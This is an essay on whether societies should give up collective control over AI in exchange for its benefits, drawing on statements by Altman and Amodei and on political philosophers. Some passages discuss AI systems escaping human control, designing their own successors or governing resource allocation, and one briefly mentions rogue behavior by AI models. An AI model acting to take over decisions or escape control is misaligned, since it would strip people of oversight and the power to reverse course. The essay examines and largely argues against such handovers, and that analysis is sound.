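# Should Society Trade Collective Control for the Benefits of AI?

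## The bargain and what AI developers have said about it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) promise cures for diseases, faster economic growth and cheaper goods. They also make most of the decisions about what to build, how fast to build it and on what terms to release it. Some critics see an implied bargain in this arrangement, in which a society gives up some collective control over a technology in exchange for its benefits. Collective control is the public's effective power, through its institutions, to decide whether, how fast and on what terms anyone builds and uses a technology, and to reverse that decision later.

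The historian Lewis Mumford described this kind of bargain in the 1960s as a "magnificent bribe." The question has become urgent because many people at the leading AI companies now expect superintelligence soon, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work.

### The parties and the terms

The bargain is between a society, including members who never use AI, and the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The society lets the developers act as they choose and tolerates the risks that follow. In return, the developers supply it with medicines, income and services. The developers get revenue, influence and the freedom to continue their work.

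Nobody signs the bargain as they would an ordinary contract, and no one can trade away just their own part of collective control, because people hold it jointly. Paying for a chatbot does not settle whether the company should train a more powerful successor, and a neighbor who refuses to pay would be affected by that successor too. The word "effective" matters in the definition because a parliament may have the legal right to forbid a dangerous model and still lack control over it, if members cannot find out what the model does or cannot act before its release.

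What a society hands over can be the decision whether and how fast to build, the rules for using what exists, or the power to reverse course. Any of these can end up with companies, with governments or with AI systems themselves, and the combinations look quite different in practice:

| Control ceded | To companies | To governments | To AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether and how fast to build | A few executives and boards set the pace | Officials set the pace out of voters' reach | AI systems design their successors with little human direction |
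| Rules of use | Company policy fixes what a model will do, and for whom | Officials fix the rules without answering to courts or legislatures | AI systems allocate money or care on their own judgment |
| Power to reverse course | The society depends on a supplier it cannot replace | Rulers use AI to make themselves hard to remove | Nobody can switch the systems off or take decisions back |

Governments are harder to classify, because a public normally exercises its control through them. A law that a legislature passes and can repeal is an exercise of collective control. The public cedes control only when the officials who direct AI no longer have to answer to the public.

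The bottom row matters most. A city that licenses driverless taxis has let AI systems do the driving, but it can cancel the license if there are too many crashes. Without that option, a mistake about what to build or how to use it becomes permanent. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* recounts a podcast interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described a similar danger. He named two ways AI could go badly wrong. People might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control of the future to far more capable systems and be unable to recover it, or one person, company or country might become far too powerful relative to everyone else.

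People could plausibly give up control "accidentally." OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's own views, describes a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital better than people can. If human involvement only slows the business down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop running it themselves. Once competition has pushed firms everywhere to do the same, people will have lost their primacy over commerce without anyone voting, or even deciding, to give it up. The essay's title refers to the belief that human primacy will end in some such way, which its author finds common in the technology industry but seldom hears stated aloud.

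### Altman's "some bad things"

Altman has described the bargain in order to reject it. In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, he parodied how the industry talks to the public. Exame's *Criador do ChatGPT diz que líderes de IA agem como 'ditadores benevolentes'* (2026) reports that in the parody, the industry offers the "dear peasants" a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment if they stop complaining and trust a set of benevolent dictators with every decision about the future. Altman said that people care a great deal about being able to design together where society goes, and that few in the field give this much thought. In the same interview, also covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he said, "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future."

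It is less clear whether he objects to the terms or the wording. In much of the August interview, he attributed public hostility to poor explanation, and in November he called the offer of a cancer cure in return for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" a "terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* reports that some commentators responded to the August interview by saying that the public understands the message well enough and rejects the "risk-and-trust bargain" behind it.

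In October 2026 Altman told Politico's Decoded newsletter that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits "and people having the agency". Critics quote this sentence more readily than any other as an open statement of the bargain. According to a Reuters account carried by The Standard, Altman was explaining where OpenAI differs from Anthropic on regulation. He said he would not take a trade that guaranteed no major hacks, no misuse and no scams, because he expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than harm with AI. He understood, but did not share, the view that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco" should hold it, prevent all harm and dole out the benefits. He called that arrangement "a completely unacceptable trade-off".

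He also set a limit. The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* quotes him as unwilling to "accept really catastrophic risk", such as "a serious loss of control to AI".

As a whole, the passage describes a different exchange from the bargain. Altman asks people to tolerate some harm, and he counts agency among the things they get in return. He rejects an arrangement much closer to the bargain, in which one AI company has control and everyone else receives gifts from it.

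Altman's position still leaves developers with much of the control. In the October interview, "agency" mostly means broad access to the technology, but a person can have access to a model and no say in whether the next one gets built. Competition between laboratories, which Altman favors, keeps any single company from deciding for everybody, but companies as a group still set the pace. Somebody also has to draw the line between the bad things the world should accept and the catastrophic ones it should not. Altman offered his own view of where it lies, as anyone can, but OpenAI acts on its view each time it releases a model, while the rest of society, by his account, "figures out the resilience" as the harms arrive.

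The gap between the two companies may be narrower than he suggested. The Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* points out that OpenAI had recently backed tougher rules after hacking incidents and rogue behavior by its models, and that Altman had publicly endorsed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call to pace development.

### The dispute over Anthropic

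The following month, the argument shifted from giving control to companies to giving it to AI systems. On November 25, 2026, Axios published Madison Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) described a view "common" inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. On this view, people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, and refusing to hand over control likewise becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that Amodei has often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

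Mills supported the report with statements Amodei had made over the years. In a February interview, Amodei said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay from the same year, describes one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on principles derived from human values. But Mills also recorded Amodei's remark that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans make worse decisions than AI.

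Amodei replied the same day in a post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces in full. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. His main argument responds to defenders of autocracy, who he wrote have claimed for millennia that autocracies make better and faster decisions than democracies. He doubts the claim, but wrote that even if it were true, no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". The same argument, in his view, "applies word for word against governance by AI".

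The strongest point of the self-driving-car reasoning is that the right to decide depends on competence, so control should pass to AI as soon as AI is good enough. Under Amodei's argument, no level of competence justifies handing over government.

He then separated governing from doing tasks. An AI that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes a whole program is not running the world, and on automation of this kind he called his view "mixed". It will save many lives, he wrote, but he listed reasons for holding back in places:

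- AI that builds its own successors too independently may improve faster than people can control.
- Fast automation may throw people out of work before they can adapt.
- Developers may be unable to trust safety research that an AI has done.
- People may simply want to go on doing some things themselves.

No single party should settle such cases, in his view. Society, governments, AI companies and individual consumers would each decide some of them.

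Amodei's reply answers the report fairly well on his own views. His remark about life-critical cases fits the delegation of tasks, and his insistence that people should sometimes stay in charge, even when that leads to worse decisions, fits his argument about legitimacy. The passage on AI systems distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the reply, because deciding who gets what across an economy is much of what governments do, but he offered it as one possibility among others. The reply settles little about the views of Anthropic's staff, since he spoke for himself. The evidence about their views consists of anonymous accounts and an old planning slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes the fuller wording to the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In that wording, the phrase appears in parentheses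 inside a question about the company's vision for a better world. It could be a goal, a joke or a placeholder, so it is weak evidence.

The line between tasks and government is clear at the extremes but blurred in between. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observed that the industry finds it increasingly difficult to keep the two apart. Amodei lists building the next AI model as a task, yet whoever controls that task controls how fast the technology advances, which is the first thing a society can cede. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that Claude made over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that each version of Claude accelerates the development of the next. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" here but did not say where they should fall. If the market pressure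 described in *The Silent Consensus* is real, a long series of sensible decisions about tasks could gradually change who governs.

Other executives also appeared to take sides. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written a few days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*. Amodei seems right about the products, since every large developer is selling systems that do more and more work unsupervised.

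### Is it fair to call this a bargain?

No developer offers the bargain in these terms. Altman has mocked it and Amodei has called its most extreme form a terrible idea. Critics infer it from the companies' actions and promises taken together, but that inference is open to dispute.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that if AI will change the world as much as Amodei expects, a legitimate process would first ask the public whether to build it at all. Developers have asked the public only how to adjust it. Anthropic worked with a nonprofit to gather the views of about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but the company decided whether and how to use the answers. When asked on CBS in September whether he would give up the technology to the government, Amodei spoke of "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of democracies and called it "the work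 of years". He has also written that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates hold, that AI would arrive before joint governance, and the public would have a say only after it was built.

Developers' openness about the danger strengthens this case. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI act as people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. He added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic continued its work, and a company that continues under such an estimate has judged, on behalf of people it did not ask, that the potential gains are worth the risk. When a television interviewer asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly,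 no one" (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei notes in his post that Anthropic refused to let its models be used in autonomous weapons, even in the face of legal sanctions. Many people would applaud that decision, but it can also show where power lies, since a company, against the wishes of an elected government, was deciding how its models could be used.

There is also a substantial case against the reading that AI developers are offering cures in exchange for the public's silence. In July 2026 Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, and more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories petitioned Washington for international tools to slow development, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) records. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own and want governments, rivals and outside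 institutions to restrain all of them. Amodei said in the 2025 television interview that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. These statements may be insincere, but people who wanted to keep control would be unlikely to ask others to restrain them.

Elected governments have not lost their powers either. President Trump largely dismissed calls for new restrictions, arguing that they would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals, and his September meeting with technology executives produced a voluntary agreement. Voters may think that was a bad decision, but they can replace the official who made it, and a successor could decide differently. When a government chooses not to regulate, developers' freedom comes at least partly from the public's own institutions.

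The idea of a bargain poorly describes what AI developers want, because their stated positions and some of their lobbying contradict it. It better describes the public's role in deciding whether and how fast to build AI, since a few companies have in practice been deciding this while they discuss the rules of use with everyone else. The claim that people are ceding control to AI systems is so far based mostly on forecasts and anonymous reports, although AI's growing share of AI research gives it some support.

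"Bargain" may be too generous a word for the arrangement, because it implies an offer that people could have declined. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* calls Amodei's choice to build "nonconsensual". Offers to share the proceeds, such as OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund (a publicly owned investment fund that pays its returns to citizens or spends them on their behalf), do not answer that complaint, because people can receive a dividend from a decision they had no part in.

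## Whether material gains can justify giving up collective control

Even if developers are right that AI will cure diseases and make most people richer, whether a society should give up some collective control in return depends on why that control is worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes two kinds of answer. In an instrumental theory, democracy's value depends on its consequences, compared with those of other ways of making political decisions. In an intrinsic theory, the method itself has value, for example because it is fair to give everyone a say when people disagree.

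For someone who holds a purely instrumental theory, the case for accepting the bargain is short:

1. Self-government matters only for its results, so a society should choose whichever arrangement gives the best results.
2. Results would be better if the public had less control over AI.
3. The society should therefore choose an arrangement that gives the public less control.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to deny either that only results matter or that the results would be better.

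### The instrumental case

In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, the philosopher Richard Arneson (2019) holds that a society should have whichever political system would bring about the best consequences, as judged by impartial moral principles. Those consequences can include respect for rights and people treating one another as equals, as well as wealth. Arneson supports democracy because he thinks it does best on this test in most modern conditions. The political philosopher Jason Brennan judges democracy's results less favorably. In a post about his book *Against Democracy*, Brennan (2016) called the choice between democracy and epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people with more knowledge, "purely instrumental".

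Neither was discussing AI, but Arneson's examples fit the bargain well. In one, five strangers are roped together high on a steep mountain. Three have guided people to safety before, and two know nothing about climbing. The novices ask for an equal vote on the route, since every decision affects all five. The others refuse and, being stronger, impose their choice. Arneson sides with the experienced climbers because he thinks nobody has a right to share in a decision if their taking part makes it worse and puts other people at serious risk. He would say the same if a mistake led only to broken bones or a freezing night, and even if the descent took the rest of their lives.

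The case for novice climbers deferring to expert leaders is less convincing if the climb never ends than if it is short. Over the years the novices would learn to climb, and the leaders would develop interests of their own, such as who carries the packs. Similarly, we can't infer much from a ruler's initial skill about what the people will learn or what interests the ruler will develop.

Arneson's other example makes the strongest case, because the gains go to people in desperate need. A boat full of refugees sinks near a beach. Everyone on the beach who can help without unreasonable sacrifice has a duty to do so, and useless gestures like praying to the ocean do not fulfill that duty. A few sunbathers have lifeguard training, and only they can organize a rescue that saves everybody, provided the others follow their orders. Arneson concludes that the duty to rescue implies a duty to obey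 the lifeguards.

If AI developers are the lifeguards, the people drowning are those with incurable diseases and those in extreme poverty. A citizen who insists on public control then looks more like a sunbather arguing about procedure while others drown than like someone defending a right. This version of the argument also answers the objection that people may turn down a benefit if they prefer their independence, because turning it down for a dying stranger is much harder to justify than turning it down for themselves.

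Arneson, though, limits the duty to sacrifices of reasonable size. It requires people to cooperate with an undemocratic government only if no democratic one could function, which he calls a "big if". A lifeguard's authority is also temporary, since nobody has to obey it once the swimmers are ashore.

### Would the results be better?

Past attempts at rule by people who claimed to know best give little reason to expect that it would produce better results than democracy has. In a review of Brennan's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the political philosopher Thomas Christiano writes that modern democracies prevent famines, do not go to war with one another and protect basic human rights far better than other states do. He adds that since universal suffrage, they have also built welfare states that greatly reduced poverty.

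Brennan says nobody has yet tried epistocracy. Christiano answers that the ruling parties of the Soviet Union and China claimed to know people's true interests better than the people did, and that defenders of restricted voting in nineteenth-century Europe could make the same claim for the propertied classes. He thinks these governments mostly did badly, though he allows that China may now do better in some ways. He also concedes that the comparison is unclear because the European states were at an earlier stage of development.

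Christiano thinks democracies have looked after poor people largely because poor people have some power in them, which matters for the beach rescue. If he is right, a society that gives up collective control to help its poorest members also weakens one of the main reasons governments have had to help them, because those members lose their share of control along with everyone else.

Defenders of the bargain can fairly reply that none of those governments had AI, and that a system that really did know better might succeed where self-appointed experts failed. They can also reply that Christiano compares whole political systems, while the bargain might leave elections in place and take only AI development out of voters' effective reach. Arneson adds that some problems may be too hard for democracies, such as climate change, where voters would have to make large sacrifices for future generations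 and distant strangers. But he warns that a fault in democracy does not show that any available alternative would do better. So far, the historical record does not support the prediction that the bargain would improve results, but it cannot refute it either.

### Mumford's bribe and Loeb's blackmail

Lewis Mumford thought that people who compare results tend to overlook the loss of control. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964), he used "technics" to mean tools together with the way people organize their use. Democratic technics are small in scale and controlled by the craftsman or farmer who uses them, while authoritarian technics are large and centralized. He traced the authoritarian kind to the early kings who drilled thousands of laborers into a single workforce, and he saw it return in modern factories, nuclear weapons and computers.

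He then asked why free people had accepted this, and answered that the modern system, unlike its ancient forerunners, shares its goods with everybody. Each person may have food, housing, medical care and entertainment in quantities that few once enjoyed. In return, they must ask only for what the system provides, and take all of it. This is the "magnificent bribe", and he wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains". He did not deny that the goods were real, and he called his account a warning, not a prediction.

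People who trade collective control for the benefits of AI may be better off the next day and still have lost the means to change their minds. A comparison of results at one moment would miss that loss. A careful instrumentalist, who judges collective control by its results, can count the loss among those results, but only by looking well beyond the first benefits.

Mumford understates how much mass technology freed people. By his own account, farming once took the labor of about 90 percent of the population. A child born into such a society had little choice of work, however independent the village was from the king. Mumford also claimed that centralized technics had "increasingly nullified" political democracy, yet workers and women in many countries won the vote, and used it, during the century of mass production. Large technical systems and popular power can evidently grow together. Still,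 a narrower version of his argument holds. Real benefits can win people's consent to an arrangement they will later find hard to leave.

The historian Zachary Loeb develops that point in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, arguing that the bribe works while a technology is new, and that fear keeps people using it once they depend on it. Someone joins a social network for what it offers, then years later sees its faults but stays because leaving would mean losing touch with friends and events. In *The Magnificent Bribe*, a shorter essay in Real Life, Loeb observes that luxuries turn into necessities in this way.

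Loeb's examples mostly concern individuals, and individuals can be stuck with something that the public still controls. Hardly anyone can live comfortably without electricity, but a legislature can set the terms on which companies supply it. Dependence does make that power harder to use. If hospitals and banks ran on one company's AI, a parliament could keep the legal right to shut it down but never dare to do so. "Blackmail" overstates this, since nobody has to make a threat, but Loeb is right that a society can lose control through dependence alone.

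### Rawls's order of priority

The political philosopher John Rawls would reject the trade even if the gains were as large as promised. His theory of justice, which Arneson sets out to criticize its commitment to democracy, gives everyone an equal claim to a set of basic liberties, including the vote, freedom of speech, liberty of conscience and freedom from arbitrary arrest. It allows economic inequalities if they are attached to positions open to all on fair terms and bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The liberties take strict priority, so no increase in income can justify losing one, even if all the money goes to the poor.

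Strict priority would forbid giving up even a small part of a basic liberty for an enormous gain in other goods. Arneson suggests in passing that the best version of Rawls's theory may have to drop this rule.

It is also unclear how much collective control the rule protects. If everyone can vote but the legislature leaves AI to the companies, no one has lost a liberty on Rawls's list. But Rawls required more than a formal right to vote. He held that people with equal political talent and ambition should have the same chance of holding office, whatever class they come from. Companies rich enough to decide who wins elections would violate that requirement, even if everyone could still vote.

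In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls ranked basic liberties above material gains only for societies that had reached reasonably favorable conditions. He allowed a poorer society to limit those liberties if that was necessary to reach the point where everyone could enjoy them. On this view, a country where many children die of treatable diseases might be justified in accepting AI systems on terms that a rich country should refuse. But the exception covers only limits that lead toward liberty, so it does not permit a permanent surrender of control. It also does little to justify the wider trade of control for AI's benefits, because poor countries mostly do not decide how fast anyone builds frontier models. Their need gives rich countries a strong reason to share medicines, but a much weaker one to let developers decide how fast to build those models.

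Arneson asks why the vote belongs on Rawls's list of basic liberties at all. He imagines a party with a monopoly of power that faithfully enforces the rest of Rawls's theory. Citizens have free speech, freedom of conscience, the rule of law and fair opportunities, and the economy works for the poorest. His question is what these citizens lose by not having a vote.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit answers that they hold all these things by permission. He belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines domination as being subject to another agent's power to interfere at will in one's choices, whether or not the agent ever uses it. An employer who could fire workers for their political opinions, but chooses to let them speak, still dominates them.

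In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Mounk, Pettit gives the Roman example of a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything. The Romans still considered the slave unfree. Pettit also recalls that when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in the 1760s, it declared that it kept the right to tax the American colonies as it wished. The colonists objected to the declaration even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

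One objection to trading collective control for material gains applies even if AI developers behave well. If a whole country relied on one developer for medical care, and the developer could change the terms or withdraw the service whenever it liked, people there would live under its power however well it treated them.

For Pettit, an agent dominates others only if it has the power now and knows it. The possibility that someone will gain such power is only a risk of domination, and people should worry about it in proportion to its likelihood. By this standard, a company that sells a chatbot dominates hardly anyone, and the prospect of AI systems that nobody can switch off is so far only a risk.

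Arneson replies by imagining a troll who lives under a bridge and could stop people from crossing, but everybody knows it never will. The troll's unused power seems a small evil compared with actual bullying. If an equally harmless, all-powerful ruler were the only way to stop citizens from bullying one another, Arneson thinks anyone who wanted to minimize domination should choose the ruler. The reply works if the ruler is certain to stay harmless. Arneson can stipulate this about a troll, but people who hand power to a company or an AI system have to judge its character, and that of its successors, with much less certainty.

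Another objection, from Brennan, is that a single vote protects a person about as much as a bucket does in a flood, because one vote almost never changes anything. He argues that if a test of basic political knowledge excluded the worst-informed 5 percent of voters, the other 95 percent would not suddenly dominate them, as long as the courts, public forums and other checks stayed in place.

Brennan is right about the single vote, but Pettit relies on a system in which people can elect legislators, sue the government, protest, and appeal to independent judges. Pettit's test is whether people who lose a decision, like residents who get a new prison near their homes, have good reason to think it was tough luck and not the result of officials' ill will. A mild epistocracy might pass that test. The bargain is less likely to, because it weakens the checks on power wherever AI is concerned, while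 Brennan's example keeps them.

### An equal say for its own sake

Christiano gives another reason to think that more than results is at stake. Political power helps people advance their interests, but people disagree deeply about what it means to treat everyone's interests equally, so no neutral measure can show whether a policy has done it. Giving everyone equal power is a fair way to settle the disagreement, and a society that gives some people less power publicly treats them as inferiors. The disagreement also makes it harder to claim that the bargain would produce better results, because people who disagree about justice will disagree about which results are better.

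Niko Kolodny, another political philosopher, starts from the idea that no one should have to live as someone else's inferior. On his view, which both Arneson and Pettit examine, democracy matters largely because when citizens have equal influence over a decision, none of them is superior to the others.

Arneson's best reply draws on the history of Northern Ireland. A permanent Protestant majority could use fair elections to pass laws that put Catholics beneath Protestants, creating a rigid hierarchy even though everyone has the vote. The example shows that an equal say does not guarantee equality, but not that it is worthless, since Catholics would have been even worse off if they had also lost their votes.

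Kolodny's complaint about inferiority counts heavily against rule by a few executives, but it may not count against rule by an AI system that no group of people directs. He holds that only a human being can be someone's superior in the relevant sense. If such a system governed, all citizens would have equal influence because none would have any. Arneson notes that Kolodny's ideal permits this kind of equality, for example when a random process that nobody controls determines policy.

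The other arguments do not have this gap. Pettit treats any system as an agent if it reliably pursues goals as circumstances change, guided by its representations of those circumstances, and an advanced AI system could meet that description. Christiano values equal power because power is useful to the people who hold it, and equal shares are of no use if nobody has any power.

### Knowing best and being in charge

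Justifying rule by a highly competent AI would rely especially on the inference from competence to authority, which David Estlund rejects. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he is willing to grant that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them a right to decide. In a 2006 Cato Unbound debate, he called the inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Amodei makes much the same point when he compares AI rule with autocracy.

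Estlund requires that rulers be able to justify their authority in terms that no reasonable person could reject. Experts usually fail this requirement because, although educated people may govern better in some respects, as a group they may also share biases of race or class that cancel the advantage. A citizen can reasonably suspect this even without proof. People could have a similar suspicion about an AI system that outperforms humans on every test, since it may have absorbed its makers' biases or have faults that the tests do not reveal.

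The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities order people around too, often without knowing better. He added in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". This is a good point against anyone who thinks numbers alone confer authority, but Estlund does not think so. He accepts that some bosses are legitimate and says only that superior knowledge is not enough to make them so.

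The lifeguards in the beach rescue satisfy Estlund's condition, because everybody there wants the same thing and nobody could reasonably doubt who has the training. The case is therefore not a counterexample, even though the lifeguards' skill gives everyone else a reason to obey. Such agreement is rare in politics. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper on when people should obey experts, points out that citizens often have no reason to follow political experts, or have reason to follow different ones.

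A track record could justify an AI system's authority only where people agree on what the system should do. A driving system has an agreed aim and a crash record that anyone can check, so after enough years people might have no reasonable objection to its authority on the road. No such record could show that an AI system distributes income correctly, because people disagree about what counts as correct.

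### Losing the practice of giving reasons

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that citizens who stop making such decisions may get worse at weighing reasons and imagining alternatives, much as drivers who rely on GPS forget how to read a map. She calls this loss "moral deskilling". Her book *The AI Mirror*, as summarized in *The AI Bargain* (Graeff, 2026), argues that democracy depends on a "space of moral reasons", in which people can ask why a bank denied a loan or a doctor recommended a treatment, and dispute the answer. Because today's AI models are opaque, people who cannot discuss a model's decision will tend to accept it, and so get less practice at moral reasoning.

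Human institutions are often opaque too, and banks have turned down plenty of people without giving a reason. Designers can build AI systems that show their work, and Graeff mentions projects in Taiwan and in Bowling Green, Kentucky, that used technology to bring more people into public discussion. The prediction about skills is uncertain because the comparison with GPS is only an analogy. Brennan would doubt there is much to lose, because he thinks political participation tends to make people more partisan and biased. Christiano replies that researchers describe the evidence on deliberation as mixed, and that exercises in which ordinary people hear from varied experts have gone quite well. Whether Vallor's worry comes true therefore depends more on how developers design AI and how institutions use it than on whether people use it at all.

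### Which delegations are harmless

An obvious objection applies to all these critics. Everybody already hands decisions to experts. Christiano himself points out that people know little about their cars, their toothpaste or their own bodies, and that life would come to a halt if they had to. Any argument that condemned every delegation would condemn visits to the dentist. The critics need to say what makes most of these arrangements harmless, and their own work suggests four conditions:

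- **Limits.** The expert decides particular matters for a particular time. Kolodny says that unequal power is less objectionable when it is occasional or narrow.
- **Exit.** People can leave without great cost, as a patient can change doctors.
- **Warning.** Others who understand the subject can notice failures and expose frauds. Christiano calls them "alarm bells".
- **Recall.** The people affected, or officials who answer to them, can overrule or replace the expert.

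Pettit uses lifesavers on a beach to show how little has to change for help to become domination. Lifesavers who carry out set plans for rescuing swimmers threaten nobody's freedom. But if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, they would dominate everyone on the beach, even with the same training and good intentions.

A delegation need not meet every condition fully. The state, for example, has broad power and, as Kolodny stresses, hardly anyone can escape it. Citizens can tolerate that power only because other protections are strong, above all their ability to hold officials to account. People need more power to recall a delegation when they are less free to leave it.

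Driverless taxis do well by this standard because passengers can take a bus instead and a city can withdraw the license. The decision to train a much more powerful AI model does badly, since nobody can opt out of the model's effects and outsiders know mainly what the developer tells them. Collective control then depends almost entirely on whether a government could and would stop the training or reverse the release.

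Delegations that are each harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. If AI systems take over medicine, then the inspection of medicine, and then the research through which inspectors learn their trade, each step may look sensible, but after the last one nobody understands the work well enough to warn that something has gone wrong. Vallor's worry about skills therefore matters even to someone who cares only about results.

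### What remains defensible

These arguments disagree about why collective control matters, but together they rule out almost every case for giving it up permanently. Pettit would object to a permanent transfer even if the new rulers were kind, and Rawls's exception for poor societies does not cover it. Instrumentalists could accept one in principle if they were certain of the results, but in practice they would be making an irreversible choice based on a forecast and their own idea of a good result. Arneson himself allows that any moral doctrine is probably wrong in part, which is a strong reason to keep the means of correcting it.

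Benefits are also a weak substitute for accountability. Cures and money address people's complaint that they are sick or poor, but not their complaint that someone holds unchecked power over them. An AI system's ability to make better decisions than people strengthens the case for the trade only if its superiority is obvious to every reasonable person and the task has an aim they all share.

A society can let AI systems drive, diagnose and design drugs on a very large scale while keeping the ability to stop them. It can accept orders from competent people or systems during a temporary emergency. A poor country may reasonably accept terms that a rich one should refuse, if those terms leave it better able to govern itself later.

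The hardest case is a cure that is delayed because the public insists on having a say. If a legislature takes a year to examine a new AI model, some patients may die whom the model would have saved. Under Rawls's ranking, a rich society should accept the delay if its basic liberties really depended on it. Pettit, Christiano and Kolodny give reasons to value having a say, but no way to weigh it against lives. Anyone who defends collective control has to admit that it can lead to such deaths, and that the people who die may not be the ones who wanted a say.

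## What would make a society's consent valid

A society could answer many of these objections by agreeing to the bargain. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible, which is why borrowing a neighbor's car differs from stealing it. If citizens knowingly accepted less control over AI in return for its benefits, developers would have a much better answer to the complaint that nobody elected them. But consent counts for little if it was obtained through threats or lies.

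Power can sometimes be justified without consent. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar allows that a good enough end could justify power that nobody authorized, but only if nothing less objectionable would achieve something comparable. A company could not use the medicines it supplies to justify such power if it could supply the same medicines under ordinary regulation.

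Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, lists criteria for valid consent between individuals. The person must be mentally fit, act without coercion and hold true and complete beliefs about the matter, for example. A society's consent is harder to get right, because some people agree on behalf of others and the effects may last for generations. The literature supports five conditions:

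- **Information.** People know enough about what they are accepting.
- **Alternatives.** They could reasonably refuse.
- **Baseline.** The terms are fair compared with the situation they would be in, or are entitled to be in, without the deal.
- **Authority.** Those who agree have the right to bind the other people whom the deal affects.
- **Withdrawal.** They can change their minds later.

An invented example helps to test them. A developer offers a country of ten million people new medicines and cheap electricity if the country exempts the developer's AI from all regulation for 30 years. The developer publishes little about its models, parliament accepts the offer by a narrow majority, and the agreement has no exit clause.

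### Tacit and hypothetical consent

In the example, parliament at least votes, but in reality, defenders of the bargain may have to infer consent from people using AI and putting up with its development.

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) contains the classic argument for tacit consent. Locke held that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can put them under a government. Most people never expressly consent, but Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly agrees to obey its laws for as long as they do so.

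The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that staying in a country can count as consent only if people think obeying its government is their choice, and most think they owe obedience from birth. He also doubted that many could leave, giving the example of a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

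Both replies apply to AI. If people believe AI will arrive no matter what they do, living with it doesn't mean they chose it. And a much more powerful model would affect every country, so nobody could avoid it by moving.

Even Locke's account of tacit consent gives developers little support. He thought that the obligation it creates "begins and ends with the enjoyment", and that living quietly under a country's protection does not make anyone a member of it. By analogy, people who use a chatbot agree at most to follow its rules while they use it, not to the training of its successor.

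Lazar makes a related case against the consent people give when they accept the terms of a digital service. One person's agreement has drawbacks for others, because shared data lets a company draw conclusions about people who never agreed, and nobody has the authority to agree on their behalf. Consent also counts only if there is a reasonable alternative, and opting out of the digital world altogether is too burdensome to be one. Better-written terms would solve neither problem, though Lazar still gives consent some role in making private power legitimate.

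The point about alternatives is weaker for a single product than for digital life as a whole, since someone who dislikes a chatbot can usually do without it. The point about other people matters more for AI because it holds even when refusing is easy.

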